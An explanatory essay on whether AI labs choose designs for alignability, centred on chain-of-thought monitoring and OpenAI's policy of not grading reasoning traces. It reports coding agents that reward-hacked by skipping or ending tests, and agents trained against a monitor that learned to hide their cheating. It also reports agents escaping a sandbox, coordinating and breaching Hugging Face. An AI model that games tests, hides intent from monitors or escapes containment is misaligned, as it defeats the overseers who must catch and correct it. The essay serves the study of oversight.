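# Whether safety-focused AI labs have chosen architectures and training methods because they are easier to align

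## What would count as choosing a design because it is easier to align

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable systems, employ alignment researchers and say that safety shapes how they build. Such a company can study a system it has already trained, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or restrict who may use it. Before building a system, it can also choose the kind that is easiest for people to align and check. A company could make that choice through the system's architecture or its training method, so both are relevant to whether any of these companies has done so when another design seemed likely to be more capable or cheaper.

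A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of what its layers compute and how information flows between them. A training method consists of the data, objectives and rewards that developers use to set the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers whose values the architecture leaves open. Two companies can start from the same architecture, train it differently, and end up with systems that behave quite differently.

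### Transformers and chains of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of the most capable AI systems use the same architecture, the transformer. A transformer produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program first splits the user's text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

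The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in a calculation. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the way models get around it to writing down one's working on a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, which the next pass takes as input. Asked for 4,317 times 826, a model might write that 4,317 times 800 is 3,453,600, that 4,317 times 26 is 112,242, and then that the total is 3,565,842. This written working is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers.

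The reasoning trace is useful for safety because it is text, which a person can read and an automated monitor can check for signs of intended misbehaviour. The trace is incomplete because some of the computation behind an answer is never written down. How much is written down depends partly on the architecture. A network with recurrent depth, for instance, runs the same block of layers several times before each token, so more of the work can stay in numbers that nobody can read directly.

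### What training rewards

Training usually begins by teaching the network to predict text. The training program goes through enormous quantities of text and adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) observes that this stage takes no account of human values or preferences. After this stage alone, a network will continue a document fluently, but it has not been trained to help anyone.

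Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. Reasoning models also undergo a lot of outcome-based training, where the score depends on whether the final answer is right, for example whether a sum is correct or a computer program passes its tests.

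Outcome-based training grades a model's final answer y to a question x with a reward R(x, y), which does not depend on the reasoning trace z. Training still changes the trace, because traces that lead to right answers become more common. A developer who wants the reasoning to be shorter, tidier or free of offensive content can grade it directly with a reward R(x, z, y). Researchers call this process supervision. Korbak and colleagues warn that it might make the trace a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions, though they also think it could lead models to reason in safer ways. Leaving z out of the reward, as OpenAI's policy on reasoning traces requires, is therefore a design decision even though it adds nothing to the system.

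### The alignment tax

Making a system safer often takes extra resources or reduces its performance, which researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted alignment research, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum where aligning the system removes all of its usefulness.

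*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making the term popular. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of time, and argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot always use the fastest method. Empirical work followed, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names Askell and colleagues (2021) as the first to study whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones.

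In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, described three burdens of aligning a model in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before release. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once OpenAI had data and code to reuse.

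Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned one. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%. (Three extra answers on a tenth of tasks would be 30%; the higher figure fits if the first attempt is discarded and four new answers are written.) Converting a drop in test scores into a running cost allows a direct comparison with what a company pays for computing. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

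Later definitions are more exact about the baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares a reasoning model with itself, defining the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from J(θ₀) before safety training to J(θ) afterwards, or zero if performance doesn't drop. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, so a method doesn't appear to have a low tax just because it achieves little. These definitions suit safety training better than architecture, because a company that rejects an architecture has no "before" model to score. The proper comparison is with the system the company would otherwise have built, which often doesn't exist.

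Even for safety training, where the comparison is possible, researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax is positive or negative, that is, whether the training makes models less capable or more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that greater safety came with larger losses in other abilities. Yet Anthropic's researchers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that their large RLHF models beat plain language models on almost all capability evaluations. A 2024 forum post, *The case for a negative alignment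 tax*, generalises from results like these and claims that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model.

Comparing an aligned model with a base model makes alignment look somewhat better than it should, because training a model to follow instructions is part of aligning it and also makes it worth selling. Leike reported that people significantly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, but he noted that the result left out content restrictions, which may themselves make a model less useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness, and the mixed findings support that recommendation.

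According to LessWrong's summary, Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Developers can accept it, or they can reduce it by making existing algorithms more alignable or advancing algorithms that are already alignable. A kind of system is more alignable when developers can more easily make it do what they intend and check that it does. Choosing a more alignable design reduces the tax, but if that design is also weaker or more expensive, developers must be willing to accept some of the tax as well.

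### Four conditions

A decision counts in full as choosing a design for its alignability only if it meets four conditions.

1. A real alternative existed. The company could have built a different system, and had good grounds to expect it to work.
2. Alignability was an operative reason. Without it, the company would have decided otherwise.
3. The choice cost capability or money.
4. The company kept to the choice when the cost rose.

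The first condition excludes designs that a company had to use. If no other architecture performs as well as a transformer, a company that uses one has not chosen it for its readable reasoning, even if the company values that readability. A prototype that has worked at a useful scale is a much stronger alternative than an idea in a research paper.

The second allows mixed motives. A company may like a design both because it is safer and because it is simpler to maintain, but the safety argument must have changed the result. Even a sincere statement published after the decision can leave it unclear whether that happened.

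Cost matters partly as evidence of motive, because a commercial motive explains a profitable choice much better than an expensive one. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applies similar reasoning to governments and companies in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on how costly signals can be used to reveal and judge intentions in AI. The inference has limits, since a company may also accept a cost to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit. A design that is both safer and cheaper is the ideal outcome, but it fails this condition because adopting it doesn't show what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted.

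The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and a recent decision may not have been tested against it because the cost has not yet risen. Some reversals are consistent with the condition. Korbak and colleagues caution that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning traces in their present form could get in the way of more effective safety measures. A company would still be acting on alignability if it gave up a restraint because it had found a better route to alignment, but not if it did so because a competitor had become cheaper.

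### How deep the decision goes

Decisions made in the name of safety also differ in how much of the system they change. Publishing safety research may be costly and valuable, but it changes the least, because a company can do it without changing its own models.

The next option on the scale is to add safety training to a finished model, which changes behaviour, sometimes a great deal, but leaves the architecture and most of the earlier training in place. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that some of these interventions alter refusals more readily than broader knowledge and reasoning, although the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that the effect is always shallow. A related method intervenes earlier, mixing synthetic text into the data for the prediction stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this method and presents it as attractive partly because it needs no new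 algorithm or architecture. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. If that is right, most safety work will fall at this end of the scale.

A developer goes further when it keeps a possible training signal, such as the content of the model's reasoning traces, out of the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the training efficiency or performance that developers may lose by keeping reasoning readable.

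Deciding not to use an architectural feature is a more fundamental step still, because the architecture limits what any later training can produce. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to use a new architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought. If they deploy the model, they should record that decision in its system card, the safety document published with a release. The furthest step is to build a different kind of system, with oversight as a requirement from the start. This is the riskiest option, because the company gives up much of what the industry has learned about making the standard design work.

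How deeply a choice changes a system does not determine whether it meets the four conditions. A company could meet all of them by holding back one training signal for years at a real sacrifice, while another could build an entirely new kind of system and not meet them because its reason was higher expected profits. A deeper change also does not always make a system safer, since a well-designed round of safety training may prevent more harm than an awkward new architecture.

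### An invented case

Suppose a company has two working prototypes of its next model. Design A writes its intermediate steps as text. Design B keeps most of them as internal numbers, gives equally good answers and needs 15% less computing power. The engineers want B. The safety team objects that nobody could check B's reasoning, and the chief executive chooses A for that reason. The company expects to spend $200 million a year on running the model, so the choice costs it about $30 million a year. The company has held back an architectural feature and so far meets the first three conditions.

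Two years later, running A costs $1 billion a year, and an improved B would cut that by 40%, so staying with A costs an extra $400 million a year. The safety team has found no new way to check B and still objects to it. The company switches to B, and so fails the fourth condition. The original decision was still genuine, because the company made it for the stated reason and paid for it. Together, the two decisions show roughly how much the company would pay for readable reasoning, which is at least $30 million a year but less than $400 million.

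The first decision would no longer count as choosing a design because it is easier to align if B could not yet run reliably on the company's chips and the engineers would have shelved it for at least a year whatever the safety team said. The company might still announce that it had chosen A so that people could read the model's reasoning, and everyone who worked on the announcement might believe it. But the safety argument would not have decided the matter, because B was not a real alternative that year. Nor would the company have given up the $30 million saving, since it could not have used B to get it.

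## Three readings of the labs' record

The invented company's two decisions are easy to judge because the example includes the design the company rejected, what it gave up by doing so, and why. For real companies, outsiders have public statements, published research and the systems themselves. Some people who follow the industry conclude from this evidence that the companies have shown real restraint. Others think the companies build whatever is most capable and keep any safety benefits that happen to come with it. A third group would judge systems by how much hidden reasoning they can do and how they behave in tests, rather than by the name of their architecture.

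### Restraint

The case for restraint rests mainly on how OpenAI has treated reasoning traces. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that its researchers understood the potential of monitoring the chain of thought while they were developing reasoning models. They reasoned that a model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its trace. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it "deliberately designed the product to hide the chain of thought". Pachocki says the aim was to protect the trace from pressure to supervise it.

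Hiding a reasoning trace from customers makes it easier for a company not to grade it in training. Once customers can read the trace, it becomes part of the product, and the company has a reason to make it polite and reassuring. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay on how reasoning traces may become harder to read, explains that even a summary can have this effect. Users who see a summary before they rate an answer will tend to prefer reasoning that looks confident and clean. A company that trains on those ratings indirectly grades the trace.

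Hiding the trace also makes the product less useful. The blogger nostalgebraist reported moving a task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, because its visible reasoning made it easier to write good prompts.

OpenAI also published evidence against a training method that it could have used itself. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. In the same month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that, as a general rule, developers should train a model only on its output, and not on the technique they use to inspect how it produced that output. He reasoned that a model trained on the inspection technique learns to defeat it, and developers then lose their means of noticing misbehaviour.

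Researchers at rival companies also supported keeping models' reasoning readable. Pachocki signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues in July 2025, alongside others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By September 2026 many people regarded readable reasoning as a binding norm. That month, reports appeared that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". Within hours of the first report, Pachocki responded that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models.

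This is good evidence that OpenAI had a policy and that its leaders cared about it, but weaker evidence that safety was the deciding reason for it. Pachocki says in a footnote that OpenAI also hid the trace to stop competitors from training their own models on it. He says that monitorability was the bigger priority, but he was writing two years later as an executive of the company, and the commercial reason would have favoured the same product design. The evidence is also mostly about OpenAI. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, neither it nor Google DeepMind had said publicly whether it trained against reasoning traces.

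### Following the frontier

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in September 2026 that the chain of thought was "purely a capabilities play" that coincidentally turned out to be very good for safety. Companies adopted it to get past the depth limit of a single pass. Alexander also gives two practical reasons, unrelated to oversight, for keeping the written working separate from the answer. The working can run to hundreds of pages, which no user wants to read, and the separation helps companies train the model to do its intermediate thinking well.

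The technique began outside the labs. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* traces it to anonymous posters on the message board 4chan, who noticed in late 2020 that GPT-3 solved more maths problems when they asked it to show its work. Researchers formalised it as the "scratchpad" in 2021 and as "chain of thought" in 2022. According to the essay, people got a view into machine reasoning "for free, as a side effect of the architecture".

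Some of the people working hardest to preserve readable reasoning agree that it arose by luck. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), who works at OpenAI, recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to come from networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces. People could have supervised the behaviour of such agents but not read their goals or plans. "But we were lucky," Korbak said, because agents came instead from models that had learned to understand and reason in natural language. He calls the transformer's limited depth "serendipitous" because it forces a model to write down its reasoning on hard tasks.

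OpenAI's account of its own research fits this history. Pachocki writes that from around 2017 the company concentrated on a few directions that would improve with more computing power, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He describes one early project, which scaled up recurrent networks for modelling language, as a precursor of the GPT models. The transformer has a large practical advantage over such networks because during training it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. That advantage would have given a company good reason to switch even if it had never thought about oversight.

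A company that follows the frontier still has choices. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but prioritizes automating AI research, including research on alignment. Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, takes this as evidence that companies can steer AI development, and argues that competitive pressure pushes them towards the more dangerous option. He wants companies to protect readable reasoning, but the competitive pressure he describes is a reason to doubt that they will.

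This reading explains how readable reasoning arose better than it explains why a lab would then leave it ungraded. It needs commercial motives to explain that choice, and labs have some. A hidden trace is harder for rivals to copy, and engineers can use a readable one to find out why a model ignored an instruction. Those motives may also explain why OpenAI's traces became easier to read after o3, a 2025 model whose reasoning was nearly unintelligible in places. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* suggests that OpenAI corrected this deliberately, which a company might do for safety, for debugging or for both.

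The luck and restraint readings are compatible, because a company can get readable reasoning traces by luck and later give something up to keep them. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the years since 2024, when OpenAI was selling reasoning models and knew that their traces were useful for oversight.

### Judging by depth and behaviour

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that recurrent depth saves computing power and leaves part of the model's reasoning unexpressed. Pachocki's defence was that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

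This defence rests on treating a loop as another way of adding layers. A network that runs all 128 of its layers eight times before producing a token passes through 1,024 layers, so it has as many steps in which to reason without writing anything down as an ordinary network with 1,024 layers. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a forum post that argues for a simple ban on loops, concedes that most technical experts would judge by the number of steps, since neither network is inherently harder to monitor.

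Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this idea into a measure, a proxy for the longest line of reasoning a model can follow without putting it into words. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, wants companies to share information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. By this measure, a company that rejected a looped network and then built an equally deep ordinary one would deserve no credit for restraint. Depth gives only an upper limit on hidden reasoning, so researchers also run tests that give a model a chance to misbehave, and count how often a monitor catches it by reading the trace.

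Setting the limit is difficult. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* points out that nobody has agreed on a maximum depth, and that companies don't publish the number of layers in their best models. Without an agreed number, nobody can say that a company has broken the rule. The post compares this with the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even the smallest ones, although some conventional bombs are more powerful than those. A ban on the whole category is cruder than a limit on explosive force, but everyone can tell when a country has broken it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a related worry about Astra, that a company with a working looped model could add many more loops later.

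Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, doubts that readable reasoning is the right thing to protect. In September 2026 he called it "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety" because it was always going to be fragile, and predicted that strategies built on it would eventually fail. He thought the effort to preserve it had been worthwhile, but objected to making it a principle that humans must be able to read the chain of thought. A colleague who posts as roon expected that within a year, monitors based on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean, would do at least as well as monitors that read the chain of thought. If so, a less readable architecture would weaken oversight much less than it otherwise would.

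Other researchers found that timetable implausible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected no interpretability method that strong within a year, and noted that such methods could outperform reading traces simply because traces had become useless. Neel Nanda called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety, though he works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but he feared that companies would keep adding loops. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a safeguard's eventual failure is a poor reason to break it early, when nothing is ready to replace it. Achiam may still be right about the long run, but his argument doesn't justify giving up readable reasoning now.

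### The questions that divide them

The three readings lead to different expectations on five questions of fact.

| Question | Restraint | Following the frontier | Depth and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the restraint cost? | A noticeable amount of performance or money, which the company knowingly gave up | Little, or the company recovered it through commercial benefits | It depends on the limit: banning loops gives up efficiency and may add little safety |
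| Did companies keep to it? | Yes, apart from mistakes that they disclose and work to prevent | Only while it was convenient, with little spent on catching lapses | Keeping the rule matters less than test results, which can worsen even if nobody breaks it |
| Does it survive a more efficient design? | The company rejects the design or limits its use, and accepts higher costs | The company adopts the design once it works, and extends it whenever that pays | The company can adopt the design if depth stays low and monitors still work |
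| Do designs made for oversight reach products? | Some do, even when they are weaker or more expensive | Only those that match their rivals on capability and price | Better monitors for ordinary models matter more than new kinds of model |
| Can an outsider tell a reason from a coincidence? | Partly, because a costly decision is hard to explain otherwise | Rarely, because safety and profit have usually favoured the same choice | The reason matters less, and outsiders can check the system if companies share the figures |

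Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally exposed reasoning traces to their reward systems, as Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A lapse alone doesn't show whether a company was acting out of restraint or convenience, because one that cared about its policy could still make such a mistake. But that company should then be willing to spend engineering time on preventing the next one, even if that delays a release.

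Limited use of a more efficient design is also hard to interpret. A company might stop at a few loops to keep reasoning readable, or because it had set itself a limit on depth. Alexander offers a purely economic explanation. Each extra loop uses computing power that could have gone into writing more reasoning tokens, so on a fixed budget the best number of loops may be small. These explanations lead to different predictions only when more loops would make the model better or cheaper to run. A company that follows the frontier would then add them, while a company exercising restraint would forgo the benefit.

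People who judge by depth and behaviour can avoid much of the argument about motive, but they need information that companies usually keep private. An outside researcher can test how a released model behaves but may not know how many layers it has, how often it loops them or what its training rewarded. Without those facts, the researcher may not be able to tell whether monitorability fell because of the architecture, because of the training or because a more capable model needs to write down less.

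## What leaving reasoning traces ungraded gains and costs

OpenAI's policy of leaving reasoning traces out of the reward is the clearest candidate for a training method that a leading company chose for the sake of alignment. Outsiders seldom learn what a company's training rewards, but OpenAI has described this policy publicly since 2024, and its researchers have tested grading the traces.

### OpenAI's policy from 2024 to 2026

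When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning trace from customers. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains why. If the trace was faithful and legible, OpenAI could use it to "read the mind" of the model, and thought it might one day check traces for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This required the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. But such a trace might contain things the company did not want customers to read, so it showed them a model-written summary and taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

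The passage covers two decisions, hiding the trace and leaving it untrained. A company can make either without the other, for example by hiding a trace that it still grades. OpenAI said it hid the trace after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. The only reason it gave for leaving the trace untrained was that training would spoil it for monitoring.

OpenAI also reports in the announcement that it taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them in its chain of thought. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1-preview answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length. Such training shapes what a model writes in its trace. OpenAI could still have kept its promise to leave the trace alone if it taught the rules by example and then kept the trace out of the reward during reinforcement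 learning, but it doesn't say in the announcement that it did this.

Later statements limit the policy to reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken the policy in some training runs, and then published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. There it says it has "maintained a policy against directly grading CoTs while training reasoning models". OpenAI kept the policy unchanged after the accidents.

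On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed standards for the whole industry. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is stricter than promising not to grade traces, because a grader cannot accidentally score text it never receives. It is still only a recommendation, and the guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

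OpenAI has since given monitorability a larger role in its plans. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals for limiting superintelligent systems, describes a scheme that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models passed set capability levels. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on monitorability, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

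### What a monitor catches with and without the trace

The policy makes sense only if traces reveal misbehaviour that a monitor would otherwise miss. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They studied the company's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini. Working as a coding agent, the model had to add a feature to a code repository so that the code passed its unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended.

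An agent can sometimes pass the tests without writing correct code, a form of what researchers call reward hacking. During the run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

The researchers prompted another model, GPT-4o, to look for hacking, and compared two versions of this monitor. One was given only the agent's actions and final output, and the other was also given the trace. Both hacks left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and calculate each monitor's recall, the share of hacks it flagged.

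| What the monitor saw | Recall: ending early | Recall: skipping tests | Recall: both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor missed 40 of every 100 hacks without the trace and five with it. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was slightly lower with the trace. But the researchers counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of the two known hacks, so flagging any other hack lowered precision.

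The monitor's advantage over human staff was smaller for these widespread hacks. Researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor, but the monitor detected the skipped tests first. It also flagged less common hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as copying expected answers from the test files. GPT-4o did this despite being a weaker programmer than the agent. Baker and colleagues took that as early evidence that people could use weaker models they trust to oversee stronger ones.

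They also explain why an agent would write down a plan to cheat. Models learn from human text, so their most useful reasoning is likely to be in human language. If a model writes in its trace z that the task looks hard and that skipping some tests would be easier, it becomes more likely to write code that skips tests than a genuine solution. In the paper's notation, P(hack | z) > P(genuine fix | z). Reinforcement learning strengthens traces that lead to reward, which can include written plans to cheat.

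OpenAI later repeated the comparison on a much wider range of behaviour in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), which describes 13 evaluations containing 24 test environments. Some change one feature of a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which of several known methods the model used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated. Reading traces worked substantially better than reading actions and outputs alone in almost every setting. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which monitorability was very low. OpenAI has published code and data from these evaluations so that other developers can report results for their own models.

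Leaving traces ungraded preserves useful but incomplete evidence, because even an ungraded trace can mislead a monitor. One explanation is that the model chooses an answer first and then writes a justification for it. If so, traces should be more reliable when the model cannot solve the task without writing out its working. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures in such cases but does not determine their cause. It also warns that a model could get full marks on the paper's own metric by claiming that every feature of a question had influenced it.

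### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

A developer with a good monitor might want to train the model to stop having the thoughts that the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on similar coding tasks. The agent was able to edit the tests, but they instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the agent's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This measured cheating without relying on the trace. The monitor, again GPT-4o, saw only the trace.

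A baseline agent earned its reward just for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, and its traces were open about it, so that halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. For a comparison agent, the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, which in simplified form became:

R(x, z, y) = 1 if the code y passes the tests and the monitor does not flag the trace z; otherwise 0.

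The comparison agent wrote more genuine solutions than the baseline agent and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero because the trace no longer revealed the cheating. A developer who relied on the monitor alone would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Grading the trace helped at first but later did harm. In one test, the researchers used the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions to each problem and keeping the first that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor solved more problems honestly than the baseline agent and cheated no more. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly. The filter kept the baseline agent's cheating low, but midway through training it often rejected all 32 of that agent's solutions, while the agent trained against the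 monitor could always produce one that passed.

A developer with a reliable independent measure of cheating could stop training before the traces became misleading and keep the early gains. Baker and colleagues had designed their tasks to provide such a measure, but they expected that developers would often lack one in more varied and complex work, and so could not tell when to stop. They concluded that it may be safer to leave traces unrestricted and use them only for monitoring.

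The experiment probably exaggerates how easily cheating can escape a full monitoring system. The researchers acknowledge that such simple cheating went unnoticed only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. An agent might also struggle to cheat in more elaborate ways without writing out a plan, although the researchers expect more capable models to be better at this.

Some evidence also suggests that a developer could repair the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages traces to keep information relevant to the model's output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose traces had deteriorated, including some trained directly against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour in undamaged models. If it works on frontier models, shaping traces carefully could be better for oversight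 than leaving them alone. OpenAI's policy would then be a cautious default until developers know which kinds of training are safe.

### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

Training can still change a reasoning trace that is kept out of the reward. Drori and colleagues found in November 2025 that supervising only a model's final output can also make its trace less revealing. OpenAI's December 2025 study describes one way this could happen. Some lines of reasoning tend to end in answers that score badly, so a model may earn reward more easily by avoiding them altogether, which makes the trace look cleaner even though no grader has read it.

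Baker and colleagues had listed several similar risks. The same network weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give polite, compliant answers can also affect how it reasons. A penalty for long traces, which a developer might add to save money, favors moving more of the model's work out of the trace and into its internal activations. Training on example traces before reinforcement learning could introduce habits that make reasoning harder to monitor, and reinforcement learning might then strengthen them.

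Traces are valuable because a monitor can use them to find faults in the training environment, but even this use creates some pressure toward traces that reveal less. When OpenAI's researchers fixed bugs that the monitor had exposed, they removed the hacks that the agent wrote about openly, while any hacks that its traces did not reveal continued to earn reward. Baker and colleagues thought this pressure was very slight and had no evidence that it had damaged traces in practice.

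These risks make it hard to say how much protection the policy gives. The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which tracked monitorability over two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and did not fall materially afterwards. This is reassuring, but OpenAI cautions that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

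### The attack on Hugging Face

Readable reasoning traces can be useful outside experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators used the agents' traces to help reconstruct the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

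METR also concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. A list of commands can show that an agent entered a server, but is much less likely to show why. Reasoning traces can help show the motive, but so can messages between agents, so findings about motive can't be credited to the traces alone.

The traces did not prevent the attack, because a readable record only helps if somebody reads it in time. OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system with several layers. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

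When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is favourable evidence, but OpenAI built the system with knowledge of the attack, and the replay did not measure the contribution of the traces separately from that of the other layers. The system was tested on a new incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began to review the alert three minutes later.

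It is harder to show that the policy of leaving traces ungraded made the July traces useful. They might have been just as informative if OpenAI had graded them lightly, since its analysis of the accidental grading found no clear reduction in monitorability. As a precaution, the policy lowers the chance that investigators will have to rely on traces that training has made uninformative, and a company cannot know in advance how much grading would have that effect.

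### What the restraint costs

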